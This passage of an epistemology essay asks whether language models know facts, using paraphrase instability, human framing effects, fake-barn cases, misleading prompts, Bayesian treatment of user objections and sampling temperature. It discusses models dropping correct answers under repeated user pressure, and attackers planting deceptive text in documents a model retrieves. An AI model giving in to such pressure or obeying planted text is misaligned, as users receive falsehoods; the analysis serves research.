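All of these rates depend on the assumption that rewording a prompt doesn't change the question. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite each task in the casual style of a real user. One task asked for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the most recent census. A rewritten version began "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" and then asked for the population of Paris. The original requires the agent to identify the country and its capital, but the new version supplies both. An agent that failed the original and passed the rewritten version would have solved an easier question, rather than answered the same question inconsistently.

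The checking instructions in *Hallucination-R1* would reject that paraphrase, because they forbid adding information to the original question or changing its people, places, times or numbers. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which studies how models choose whom to help first in an emergency, sent each paraphrase to two other models and discarded it if either rejected it. But a strict filter may leave only very mild rewordings. One of that paper's changes turned "Which would you deal with first, and why?" into "Which would you attend to first, and what is your reasoning?" The paper found no reliable shift in the choices of four models, but warns that other rewordings might still have an effect. Faghih and colleagues guard against very mild rewordings by dropping any paraphrase that shares 80% or more of its words with the original.

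Their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show how much a few bad paraphrases could matter. Rewording the problems lowered the average accuracy of all 13 models by similar amounts, from 3.3 to 6.4 percentage points. GPT-4.1 lost 4.3 points, and Qwen3-0.6B, a far weaker model, lost 4.4. If about 5% of the paraphrases had altered the problem, even a perfectly stable model would have lost about five points. An error rate of 5% is within the range of disagreement, mentioned earlier, between the human annotators and the automatic checks. Bad paraphrases would also explain why GPT-4.1's most frequent answer to a problem was correct almost as often as its answer to the original wording, since one bad paraphrase rarely changes a majority. The original problems may instead have been in the models' training data, which would give the original wording an advantage. The stricter checks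 mentioned earlier suggest that bad paraphrases are at most part of the explanation.

The choice of paraphraser can also favour one of the models being tested. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to write its paraphrases, and treats that model's good score on them with caution because questions in its own style may be easier for Claude. GPT-4.1-mini may have had the same advantage in Faghih and colleagues' experiment, where it wrote the paraphrases, helped check them and answered them. It doesn't seem to have benefited much, since it lost 5.3 points on GSM8K, more than GPT-4.1 did.

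A flip rate over thousands of automatic paraphrases is therefore best treated as a rough estimate of instability. Before using a single flip as evidence that a model doesn't know something, a researcher should read both prompts and both answers, then run each prompt several more times. The two wordings about Germany's capital clearly mean the same thing, but many pairs in a large experiment have never been read by a person.

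## How far human answers depend on wording

People also change their answers when somebody rewords a question, and hardly anyone concludes that people know nothing. This suggests a reply on the model's behalf, the parity argument:

1. Rewording a question can change people's answers.
2. People nevertheless know a great many things.
3. So an answer can be knowledge even if a rewording would have changed it.
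4. So a change of answer under rewording doesn't by itself show that a language model lacks knowledge.

Lines 1 and 2 may be true of different answers, so line 3 doesn't follow from them. People might waver about tax policy and know their own birthplace, but never waver about anything they know. To support line 3, the human evidence has to include someone who knew the answer to a particular question even though a trivial rewording would have changed what they said, and most of the famous evidence doesn't include such a case.

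### Preferences and opinions

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72% chose the first. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. The second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the second.

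Different students answered the two versions, so the experiment doesn't show which students would have switched. But 72% chose the certain option in one version and only 22% in the other, so if the groups were alike, at least half the students would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

The wording changed which programme the students preferred, but they didn't lose any knowledge. Anyone who read that the first programme would save 200 of the 600 people could work out that 400 would die. The safety condition doesn't apply to a preference, because a preference isn't true or false.

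Opinion surveys show similar shifts. In 1941 Donald Rugg found that 75% of Americans asked whether to allow public speeches against democracy said no, but only 54% of those asked whether to forbid them said yes. So at least 21% would have opposed the speeches under one wording but not the other. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser later confirmed the asymmetry. In *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis* (1977), they drew on national samples and warned that changing a word's tone may also alter how opinions seem to vary with education. Such effects can last for years. The General Social Survey's *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) describes two experiments from 1974, one of which added a "don't know" option to a question about the courts. Both effects largely reappeared in 1982.

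The order of the answer options usually matters less. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes the effects in human surveys as generally modest, with a preference for later options reported more often than one for earlier options. When the 2024 American National Election Studies asked people how closely they follow politics, reversing the options lowered the share choosing one of them by about 4.4 percentage points, according to Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*. The order of whole questions can have larger, sometimes dramatic, effects (*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, 2026). People also tend to agree with whatever a question asserts. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an older estimate of around 10% for this effect.

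Respondents might still know their own opinions. Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, found that the forbid/allow asymmetry arises because people with similar attitudes translate them into answers differently. If so, a respondent may know what she thinks of the speeches and still give answers that look contradictory. Her answer would then be fragile even though she has knowledge, as line 3 requires. But "forbid" is stronger than "not allow", so someone might coherently refuse both to endorse the speeches officially and to ban them. In that case, the two questions differ slightly in meaning.

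### Settled facts

Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed in 1974 that wording can also affect what people report about something they saw. They had 150 students watch a film of a car accident, then asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other and another 50 how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. A week later they asked everyone whether there had been broken glass in the film. There hadn't, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group.

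This comes much closer to supporting the parity argument, because whether there was broken glass is a matter of fact. If a student in the "hit" group correctly said that there was none, but would have said the opposite had the earlier question used the other verb, it seems at least doubtful that she knew. Many courts restrict leading questions for much the same reason, since testimony that depends on the lawyer's choice of verb is unreliable. So the experiment supports line 1 for matters of fact, but gives little support to line 3.

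"Smashed" is also not a neutral rewording, because it suggests a violent crash, and violent crashes break glass. The question therefore contained misleading evidence, which makes it more like a prompt with a false hint than like the long wording about Germany's capital.

For neutral questions about settled facts, the largest retests come from census-takers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2010 Census Content Reinterview Survey Evaluation Report* describes how interviewers telephoned households after the 2010 census and asked the census questions again. Outside Puerto Rico, the two answers differed in 1.0% of cases for a person's sex and 6.0% for race, the lowest and highest rates among the questions. In Puerto Rico, the answers about race differed in 22.2% of cases. (Race is a much less settled matter than sex on a census form, since people may reasonably describe themselves in more than one way.)

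The results for the previous census look worse. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Content and Data Quality in Census 2000* reports second interviews about 20,000 people, using the detailed questions from the census's long form. It scores each question on an index of inconsistency, which for a yes-or-no question is

I = 100 × (share of answers that changed) / (share that would change if the two answers were unrelated)

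The Bureau considers an index below 20 low and an index above 50 high. More than a third of the questions about individuals scored above 50.

The index can be high even when few people change their answers. Suppose that 20 households in 1,000 report incomplete plumbing in the census and 20 report it in the second interview, but only 10 do so both times. Then 20 households, or 2%, gave different answers. If the two answers were unrelated, the expected share would be 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.92%. The index is therefore about 51, which counts as high, although 98% of households answered the same way twice. The Bureau warns that the index is inflated for rare conditions. It also notes that in 32% of the second interviews, the respondent was not the person who had answered the census, so some of the changes are disagreements between members of a household.

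Other surveys also find that people report facts more steadily than opinions. Survey researchers define reliability as the proportion of variation in answers that comes from real differences between people rather than measurement error. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* cites an analysis by Duane Alwin, who found an average reliability of 0.85 for factual questions on the General Social Survey and 0.66 to 0.68 for the others. In *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey*, Hout and Hastings (2016) examined 293 questions that the same people had answered three times. They found that answers about demographic and religious facts were generally more reliable than answers about subjective matters, and that most of the 15 questions with reliabilities below 0.40 were about discrimination and racial stereotypes. *Measuring change and stability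 in personal culture using panel data* analysed 183 attitudes and behaviours from the same survey, and attributes most of the observed change to short-term shifts or measurement error.

These retests aren't ideal for the parity argument, because they mostly repeat a question on another occasion instead of rewording it. Still, they give no sign that people's answers about settled facts depend much on how the question is asked. When a person's recorded sex changes between a form and a phone call, somebody most likely ticked the wrong box or misheard, and the person presumably held the same true belief throughout. The support for line 1 is therefore strongest for opinions, to which safety hardly applies, and weakest for facts like a person's own birthplace, which people most clearly know.

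(Someone may also fail to recall a thing under one wording and remember it under another. Whether they knew it all along is a separate argument, and one that doesn't depend on framing effects.)

### People and models on the same questions

In one of the first systematic comparisons of models with people, *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered American survey questions in five ways that are known to shift people's answers, such as swapping "forbid" for "not allow". They also added typos and scrambled letters, which they expected not to affect people's answers. They used 2,578 pairs of questions and drew 50 answers to each question from nine models in the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families. No model followed the human pattern on all five biases, and the typos and scrambled letters significantly changed every model's answers. Models trained on human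 feedback responded less than their base versions to the changes that bias people, but usually more to the typos.

But Tjuatja and colleagues didn't ask any people the altered questions. For the typos and scrambled letters, they cite research on how people recognise words, which doesn't show that survey answers would stay the same. Assumptions about how people would respond can be wrong. Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick recount that they once found it suspicious that models did well with irrelevant or misleading instructions, because they assumed people wouldn't. When they later tested people, the assumption turned out to be false.

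In a 2023 study, Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked 80 people and three OpenAI models, including an early ChatGPT, whether sentences were grammatical. They put each sentence to each model ten times. The models' judgements were unstable and leaned towards "yes", in sharp contrast to the people's. Because the study repeated the same question, it shows the effect of randomness in the models' answers more than of wording. All three models are now long out of date.

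Newer comparisons often favour the models. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, had 81 people answer every paraphrase of questions on controversial American topics such as euthanasia. Models with at least 34 billion weights were at least as consistent as these people. The scoring may have helped the models, because it used the probabilities they gave to each option but only a single choice from each person. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.55 under every wording would count as perfectly consistent, even though two answers drawn at random from it would disagree about half the time.

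Chidichimo and colleagues compared people with nine models current in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They asked the models to answer as particular survey respondents would, so they consider too much consistency a fault. (Most of the researchers work at Artificial Societies, the organisation they named the benchmark after.) The table shows four of their comparisons.

| Change | People | Models |
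|---|---|---|
| Same personality item twice | About 73% gave the same answer | 54% for Qwen3.8-27B, 99% for Gemma 4 31B; seven of nine were above the human figure |
| Paraphrase of a question about values | About 85% agreement | About 90% for Llama 4 Scout, 100% for the other eight |
| Personality item and its opposite | About 8% contradictory answers | 21% for Llama 4 Scout, 24% for Qwen3.8-27B |
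| Answer options reversed | One option lost 4.4 points | The same option lost 0.3 points with GPT-5.6 Sol and 10.6 with Mistral Small |

A model can be more consistent than people under one kind of change and less consistent under another. Llama 4 Scout gave the same answer to identical personality items about 93% of the time, more often than people did, but it contradicted itself on opposite items more than twice as often as they did.

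Even when people and models show a similar weakness, its direction may differ. Braun tested models on nearly 38,000 variations of questions about legal texts and found that they leaned towards "no" in English, whereas people lean towards "yes". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

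None of these studies compares people and models on settled facts across neutral paraphrases, the comparison that matters most to the parity argument. It would be hard to run fairly. A person who has just answered "Berlin" will remember doing so when asked again in different words, and will repeat the answer if only to be consistent. Researchers normally give a model each wording in a fresh conversation, where it has no record of its earlier answer. Waiting a few months between questions reduces the problem for people but gives them time to learn or forget. Giving each wording to different people avoids it but shows only the net shift in a group, as with the disease problem.

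### An equal standard

The human evidence doesn't establish line 3 of the parity argument. A defender of safety can accept all of that evidence and say that when a person's answer to a factual question would in fact have flipped under a trivial rewording, the person didn't know the answer either. Our treatment of suggestible witnesses gives this reply some support.

Parity does support the more modest claim that the standard for models should be no stricter than the one for people, given the same kind of question and the same kind of change. If a model's answer about euthanasia changes between paraphrases, we should compare it with people's answers about euthanasia, not with their answers about their date of birth. If a leading question misleads the model, we should ask how often it would mislead a person.

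We can't deny that a model knows something because of one odd answer in a hundred wordings while forgiving a person the equivalent. We excuse people who believed the right answer but wrote down the wrong one, and we should excuse models too if there is comparable evidence that this happened. The evidence is usually easy to get from people, since someone who has ticked the wrong box will normally correct it as soon as we point it out.

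Millions of people rely on each model, which is a good reason to test it more thoroughly before relying on it. But it isn't a reason to demand steadier answers from models before saying that they know something, unless knowledge itself depends on what is at stake, as some philosophers hold.

Judging models and people by the same standard does little to excuse a model that answers "Berlin" to one neutral wording of a question and "Hamburg" to another. A teacher would lose confidence in a schoolchild who did the same, even though students choose differently between two disease programmes when the outcomes are described as deaths rather than lives saved.

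## Misleading prompts and the fake-barn case

A neutral rewording keeps the question the same and adds no information. Many of the prompts that make a model give up a correct answer are not neutral. Some contain a false statement, and in others the user insists that the right answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers "Berlin" to an honest question about Germany's capital, but would have answered "Hamburg" if the prompt had included a convincing falsehood. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a person in a similar position has knowledge.

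### Henry and the façades

*Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman 1976) introduced Henry, the driver in the red-barn case later used against Nozick, though Goldman has since credited the idea to Carl Ginet. Henry is driving through the country with his son, naming the things they pass, including a barn. His eyesight is excellent, the barn is in full view, and he has time to look at it carefully. Most people would say he knows that it is a barn. But he has just entered a district full of papier-mâché fakes, though he hasn't passed any yet and the barn he is looking at is real. Goldman thought that once we learned about the fakes, we would be strongly inclined to take back the claim that Henry knows.

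Henry's evidence is the same in both versions of the story. Goldman had earlier held that a belief is knowledge when the fact causes it in the right way, but the barn causes Henry's belief in both versions. Goldman now proposed that a person knows p only if they can tell the actual situation apart from every relevant possible situation in which p is false. It was always possible that Henry was looking at a façade, but in Goldman's view the fakes nearby make that possibility relevant.

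Henry's luck differs from that of the person who reads Russell's stopped clock. That person relied on a broken clock, so the way they formed the belief was faulty, but nothing is wrong with Henry's eyes or the barn. Pritchard calls Henry's kind of luck environmental, meaning that a good method works as it should in surroundings where it could easily have failed. A model that picks "Berlin" at random is lucky in its method, while one that recalls Berlin by a good process, but would have gone wrong on many other prompts it might have received, is at most lucky in its surroundings.

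### A disputed verdict

Pritchard thinks that environmental luck rules out knowledge, but others doubt that the barn case shows this. Gendler and Hawthorne (2005), in *The Real Guide to Fake Barns*, suggest that the concept of knowledge may not have consistently implied that Henry lacks knowledge until certain philosophical traditions reshaped it. Small changes to the story can unsettle people's judgements about it. One question, raised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is what we should say if there were fakes in the area but none within walking distance of the person looking at the barn.

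Sosa, who gave up safety as a condition on knowledge, now asks whether a belief is apt, meaning that it is true because the person formed it competently. An archer's shot can hit the target through skill even if a gust of wind might easily have blown it off course. Henry's belief is true because he sees well, so Sosa grants him what he calls animal knowledge, but not reflective knowledge, which also requires a competent grasp of whether one's own belief is apt. García Rodríguez (2018), in *Fake Barns and Our Epistemological Theorizing*, also grants Henry a limited sort of knowledge, and attributes the disagreement to an ambiguity in what we mean by his ability to see barns.

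People without philosophical training are often more willing to say that Henry knows. In *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues gave a version of the story to 234 people in the streets of New Brunswick, New Jersey, and in New York parks. A tornado has destroyed most of the houses in an area, and the townspeople have replaced them with façades. Gerald, driving through with his son, points out a cow and then a house, which happens to be real. Some participants rated whether Gerald knew he had seen a cow, and others whether he knew he had seen a house, from 0 ("Doesn't Know") to 6 ("Knows"). The researchers kept only the responses of the 169 people who had understood that Gerald believed he had seen the cow or house and that he was right.

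The average rating for the cow was 5.05 in one version and 5.19 in another. For the house, it was 4.11 when Gerald hadn't yet passed any façades and 4.51 when he had passed many. So the façades seem to have lowered ratings somewhat, but not below the midpoint of the scale, and passing more of them made no detectable difference. The average rating for the house was 3.64 among people over 30 and 4.89 among younger people.

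Bergenholtz, Busch and Praëm (2021), in *Further Insights on Fake-Barn Cases and Intuition Variation*, found no sign of that age difference among 348 Americans recruited online, 65.8% of whom said that Gerald knew. Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, studied 4,724 people in 19 regions of the world and found that they were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in ordinary cases than in cases of lucky true belief. But of the three stories they used, the one most like Henry's produced the smallest difference. In it, a man named Darrel correctly identifies an animal that is the only one of its species among many nearly identical animals of another species.

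These respondents may not mean by "know" what philosophers mean. Bergenholtz and colleagues looked at 104 people who said both that Gerald knew he had seen a house and that it seemed to him that he had seen more than one real house. Just over half of them also said he knew that he had seen more than one. He couldn't have known that if the other houses were façades, so some people may use "know" for whatever seems true to the person. However, the story begins with Gerald pointing out a farmhouse, which some respondents may have counted as a second real house. An argument from Henry's case to language models needs the premise that Henry doesn't know. The surveys don't show that this premise is false, but they do show that it isn't obvious enough for everyone to grant.

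### From barns to prompts

The analogy pairs the parts of Henry's story with a model in public use as follows.

| Henry's drive | The model's use |
|---|---|
| Henry's eyesight | The process that leads from a prompt to an answer |
| The real barn | An honest question |
| A façade | A prompt that misleads the model |
| The county | The stream of prompts that the model receives |
| "That is a barn" | "Berlin is the capital of Germany" |

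The last row matters because a façade in front of Henry would have made "there is a barn there" false, whereas a misleading prompt leaves Berlin the capital. The closer parallel is a variation in which Henry believes, of the particular building he is looking at, "that is a barn". This belief is narrowly safe, because a real barn couldn't easily have been a papier-mâché façade. Had he looked at a façade, he would have formed a different, false belief about a different object. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson and Pritchard count that error against Henry, but it can't be counted under Sosa's old formula. A critic of the model again has to look beyond narrow safety. Even method-wide safety needs a generous reading for Henry, since "Is that a barn?" is strictly a new question when he looks at a new building, while the model's question about Germany stays the same.

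Henry can't tell a façade from a barn while he is on the road, but a model may be able to tell a misleading prompt from an accurate one, because the false statement is in the text and may conflict with much of what the model has learned. Another of Goldman's examples fits this better. Sam sees Judy in the street and correctly takes her to be Judy, though she has an identical twin, Trudy. Sam knows that it is Judy if he regularly tells the twins apart, even if he can't say how, but not if he would have taken Trudy for Judy. A model that reliably rejects false statements about Germany's capital is like the Sam who can tell the twins apart, and only the falsehoods that would mislead it are like façades.

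It is also hard to say which prompts belong to the model's county. One model may answer millions of people in separate conversations, and somebody is probably trying to deceive it in a few of them at any moment. But a person who types an honest question is in no danger of sending a stranger's deceptive prompt by mistake. One could put every prompt in the same county because the same weights process them all, but I'd resist the equivalent argument about people. If twins with identical memories are each asked the way to the station, and a stranger is lying to one of them, we don't deny on that account that the other knows the way.

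The prompts that matter are therefore the ones that could easily have appeared in this conversation, including what this user might have typed and any documents the system might have fetched.

### How near the façades have to be

Goldman asks whether a façade would be a serious possibility for Henry if the only façades were in Sweden, or if one had once stood there but no longer did. If the mere existence of a deceptive prompt, or of a question buried in gibberish, were enough to remove knowledge, models would know almost nothing. People would know little more, since a good enough conjuror can fool almost anybody.

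Whether deceptive prompts are common seems to matter more. Goldman suggests that speakers are more likely to take an alternative seriously when it is more probable in the circumstances and when the situation in which it holds is more like the actual one. (He was inclined to think that "know" is too vague to fix a single set of relevant alternatives.) If a third of the people who ask a model about some medicine repeat a false rumour about it, the rumour is a serious possibility for the next person who asks. But if all of those people use one website, and the next person uses another where nobody has heard the rumour, the overall figure overstates the danger for that person, who is like someone looking at a barn with no façades nearby.

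A deceptive prompt can be extremely rare and still come very close to reaching a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot searches the web before it answers, and two pages rank almost equally. One is accurate, and the other is the only page on the web that makes a particular false claim. The chatbot reads the accurate page because it ranked slightly higher. If the false page would have misled it, its correct answer looks unsafe, just as Henry's belief would if a builder had nearly put the county's only façade where he saw the real barn. Under the closeness standard, safety depends on what could easily have happened, so what matters is whether a deceptive prompt nearly arrived. Frequency is mainly evidence of how often such near arrivals occur.

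This bears on adversarial prompts, which people design to make a model fail. An attacker who types such a prompt into their own conversation is unlikely to affect what the model tells anyone else. But an attacker who can plant deceptive text in documents that the model reads for other people puts those people in a position like that of the driver surrounded by barn façades.

### The glass in its packing

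A defender of the model may accept that a misleading prompt was a close possibility and still deny that it shows a lack of knowledge. A glass packed in foam won't break when you drop it, but it is still fragile. Philosophers say the packing masks the glass's disposition to break, an idea that owes much to Mark Johnston's work in the early 1990s. People's knowledge seems open to masking too. You know your telephone number even if you can't recite it while someone shouts random digits in your ear. On this view, a model may still know the capital of Germany when a false statement in the prompt stops it from showing that knowledge.

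If that is right, it also answers the charge that the model's belief is unsafe, because safety concerns false beliefs. A misled model that outputs "Hamburg" while still holding the information that the capital is Berlin has given a false answer, but perhaps without believing it. A user who trusts that answer would still believe something false, whatever the model's weights contained.

The reply needs evidence of the hidden knowledge beyond the model's correct answers. Otherwise it would excuse any failure, including those of a student who guesses and blames the wording whenever the guess is wrong. When a glass packed in foam doesn't break, we can point to the foam and explain how it absorbs the blow. For the model, the misled conversation is a better place to look for evidence than a new one with the false statement deleted. The model may answer "Berlin" again in the new conversation, but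 the same weights will usually give the same answer to the same prompt, whether or not that answer was ever knowledge. If the model says "Hamburg" in the misled conversation but still places the German parliament in Berlin when it plans a visitor's day, it has apparently kept some of the information. If it sends the visitor to Hamburg to see the parliament, the false statement seems to have changed what it believes, at least for that conversation. Researchers can also check whether its internal states still represent the truth.

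The comparison with packing also fails if the supposed mask is present in ordinary conditions. A glass that survives every ordinary knock without packing isn't fragile. Likewise, if common questions and harmless asides are enough to make the model answer wrongly, the simplest explanation is that it never had a firm disposition to answer correctly.

Some conditions remove a disposition instead of hiding it. If you heat a glass until it softens, it is no longer fragile. In Harman's story of the dead dictator, readers who believed the newspapers' false denials no longer knew that he was dead, because they no longer believed it. A credible falsehood in the prompt can make a model lose knowledge in the same way if the model treats its prompt as evidence, and there may be nothing wrong with a model that treats its prompt that way.

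### Disagreement as evidence

A user who disputes a correct answer is putting pressure on the model, but is also giving it testimony. How far the model should move depends on how confident it was and on how often users object to right and wrong answers. Let c be its confidence in its answer, r the chance that a user objects when the answer is right, and w the chance that a user objects when it is wrong. By Bayes' theorem, its confidence after one objection should be

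c × r / (c × r + (1 − c) × w)

If users object to 5% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, a model that was 95% confident about the use of an obscure drug should be about 66% confident after an objection. It should sound less certain, and perhaps check, but keep its answer. A model that was 99.9% confident about the capital of Germany should still be about 99% confident. If the same user repeats the objection without giving a reason, the model's confidence should hardly change again, since someone who has objected once would probably insist whether or not they were right. A model that drops "Berlin" on the third complaint, having learned nothing since the first, is yielding to pressure.

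Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, looked at both added statements and disagreement. They tested 12 open models with between 3 and 72 billion weights on city locations, medical uses of drugs and word definitions. Their idea is that two beliefs can be equally strong alone but not equally secure. A model might give "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" the same support, yet also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more vulnerable. They define the stability of a believed statement P as

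γ(P) = the share of other statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t

Here x ranges over the statements the model does not disbelieve, and t is the lowest probability it gives to anything it believes. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, estimated these probabilities from sentences of the form "Given x, P".

The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical uses. Adding another statement therefore took a belief about a city below the threshold roughly one time in eight, and a medical belief more than one time in four. These figures probably overstate how much the beliefs weakened. The scoring treats "Given x, P" as neither true nor false when x is false, so uncertainty about x can lower the score even when there is no uncertainty about P.

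In a separate test, the models judged statements true or false and then faced three objections from a user. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and measured how much the probability of the first judgement changed on average after each objection. It changed more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians between about 1 and 3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 combinations.

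There is weak evidence that models more easily give up beliefs that fit badly with their other beliefs. The experiment does not show how often models abandon correct answers, because it counts rises in confidence as well as falls, and the beliefs tested did not have to be true. The newest of the 12 models came out in March 2025, so the results are a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 handle disagreement.

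Dies and colleagues note that stability isn't always good, since a model that kept a mistake against all the evidence would be very stable. To separate fragility from proper revision, they say, researchers would have to vary how relevant, reliable and forceful the new information is. A simple version would have users dispute right and wrong answers in the same words, without giving reasons. If a model changes its right answers as often as its wrong ones, it is responding only to the objection, but if it changes mostly wrong answers, it is also using some of the information it has about the question. A model trained never to change its answers would fail this test too, because it would keep its errors.

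A model that gives in to users too easily may still know some answers that nobody has challenged. If it would have believed "Hamburg" only because a user said so, it would have used a different method from the one that produced "Berlin", much as Nozick's grandmother would have relied on her family instead of her eyes. This defence doesn't cover a correct answer that the user suggested. If a user writes "It's Berlin, isn't it?" and the model agrees, but would have agreed just as readily to Hamburg, both answers come from the same habit of agreeing, and the true one is no better founded than the false one.

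## Randomness in the choice of words

A user can type exactly the same question twice and get "Berlin" the first time and "Hamburg" the second, because the model draws each word at random from the possible next words. Engineers use the temperature setting to control how random that draw is.

### How temperature works

The model first computes a score for each possible next word, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of word i and T is the temperature, then

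P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A low temperature magnifies the differences between scores, so the top word gets more of the probability. A high temperature shrinks them. Suppose that only Berlin and Hamburg are in the running, and that Berlin's score is higher by 3. The formula then reduces to

P(Berlin) = 1 / (1 + exp(−3 / T))

| Temperature | Berlin | Chance of Hamburg |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 1 in 11 trillion |
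| 0.5 | 99.8% | 1 in 404 |
| 1 | 95.3% | 1 in 21 |
| 2 | 81.8% | 2 in 11 |

The formula would divide by zero at temperature zero, so engineers make that setting always choose the top-scoring word (greedy decoding). The weights, prompt and scores are the same in every row, and Berlin always ranks first.

### Chance and closeness

Suppose the model answers Berlin at temperature 1. It had a 1 in 21 chance of answering Hamburg to the same prompt, and it isn't obvious whether that makes the correct answer unsafe.

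On the strictest view, anything with a chance above zero of happening does happen in some close possibility, so any chance of error counts as a nearby case of error. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio state this principle in *Knowledge and Objective Chance*. They think a defender of safety has to reject it, because otherwise nobody could know that a dropped marble will land on the floor, since quantum physics seems to allow a minute chance that it will pass straight through the house.

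Applied to the table, the principle makes the answer unsafe at every temperature above zero, and no safer at 0.1 than at 2. It also makes knowledge depend on an odd engineering detail. Many systems use nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable words that together reach a set share of the probability, say 90%. At temperature 1 Berlin alone reaches 90%, so the system can no longer output Hamburg, though it still can at temperature 2. It's hard to believe that the model comes to know the capital of Germany when an engineer switches on nucleus sampling, since the model's scores don't change.

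On a weaker principle, whatever has a *high* chance of happening happens in some close possibility. This is much harder to deny. If a washing machine will probably break down, it could easily break down. Hamburg's chance isn't high in any row of the table, so the weaker principle doesn't seem to make a single answer unsafe. But suppose a hundred people ask the question at temperature 1. The chance that at least one of them gets Hamburg is about 99%. (At temperature 0.5, it takes a thousand people to bring the chance to 92%.) By the weaker principle, then, at least one of them gets Hamburg in some close possibility. So at least one of the hundred answers is unsafe, even if all of them turn out to be Berlin. Since the answers are all alike, there is no good reason to call one unsafe and another safe.

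Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio make this argument with a crowd of people who each drop a marble. It has the strange result that whether you know where your marble will land depends on how many strangers are dropping theirs. They consider three ways out:

- **Tolerate a few errors in close cases.** This lets in too much luck. Someone strikes a dry match of a brand that has always lit for her, and believes that it will light. Friction fails to light this one, but a freak burst of radiation does. Her belief is true in most close cases, yet she doesn't seem to have known.
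- **Judge closeness separately for each belief.** Strangers' draws then stop mattering, and all hundred answers may be safe. The cost is that a person could know each of a hundred things without being in a position to know all of them together.
- **Deny that chance and closeness are systematically linked.** This weakens the tie between knowledge and danger that made safety attractive in the first place.

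Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, holds that safety is "modal, not probabilistic, in structure", so an improbable error need not be a close one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out one of his arguments. If a man was safe from being shot by X, by Y, by Z and by anybody else, it follows that he was safe from being shot. This inference holds if "safe" means that nobody shoots him in any close case, but not if it means "at small risk", because small risks add up.

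Williamson also thinks that people can know very improbable truths. Suppose before a lottery draw you give the name "Lucky" to whichever ticket will win. You know that Lucky will win, although that ticket has no better chance than any other.

On this view the percentages in the table don't determine whether the answer is safe. Chance affects only which answer comes out, not what Germany's capital is, and the answer is drawn very much as in a lottery. The program generates a number between 0 and 1 and outputs Hamburg if the number is above 0.953 at temperature 1, or above 0.998 at temperature 0.5. *Three conceptions of risk* points out that adding tickets to a fair lottery makes each win less probable but no more distant. Lowering the temperature seems to do the same to Hamburg, since it would still take only a different number to produce it. So anyone who thinks, with Pritchard, that a lottery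 win is always a close possibility should count the answer as unsafe at every temperature above zero, as it is on the strictest view.

Williamson could reply that an error with a chance of 1 in 11 trillion is like the marble case rather than the lottery case. But he would need a reason other than the size of the number, because the same mechanism produces the error at temperature 0.1 and at temperature 2. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio remark that the marble case can itself look like a lottery with an immense number of tickets. At temperature 2 the two views agree in practice, since an error with a chance of 2 in 11 could obviously have happened easily. At 0.1 the strictest view looks absurd, and Williamson's view at least allows us to say so. At 0.5 and 1, his view gives no clear verdict.

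The draw may involve no chance at all. Most programs compute their "random" numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting number called a seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an option in SGLang, a program for running language models, that lets users set the seed for each request, so that an answer repeats exactly even above temperature zero. Given the seed, the chance of drawing "Hamburg" was zero. If closeness meant objective chance, every correct answer would then be safe. According to 3:16 AM's *A landscape of tensions*, Hawthorne raises a general form of this problem, which is that reading closeness as chance makes beliefs about the past trivially safe. A fair test has to let the seed vary, because the user didn't choose it and it could easily have been different.

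### A slip of the tongue

Someone who knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany may say "Bonn" by a slip of the tongue, and nobody concludes that they believed it was Bonn. A defender of the model can compare the random draw of a word to such a slip. The model computes its scores before the program draws a word, the draw uses no information about Germany, and Berlin's score is ahead by 3 whichever word is drawn. On this account, temperature affects how faithfully the output expresses the model's state, but not what the model knows.

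The comparison works best when the answer is short and one candidate is well ahead. If the two scores are equal, the model's state doesn't favour either city, and the model answers Berlin only because of the random draw, like a student who tosses a coin to choose between two answers.

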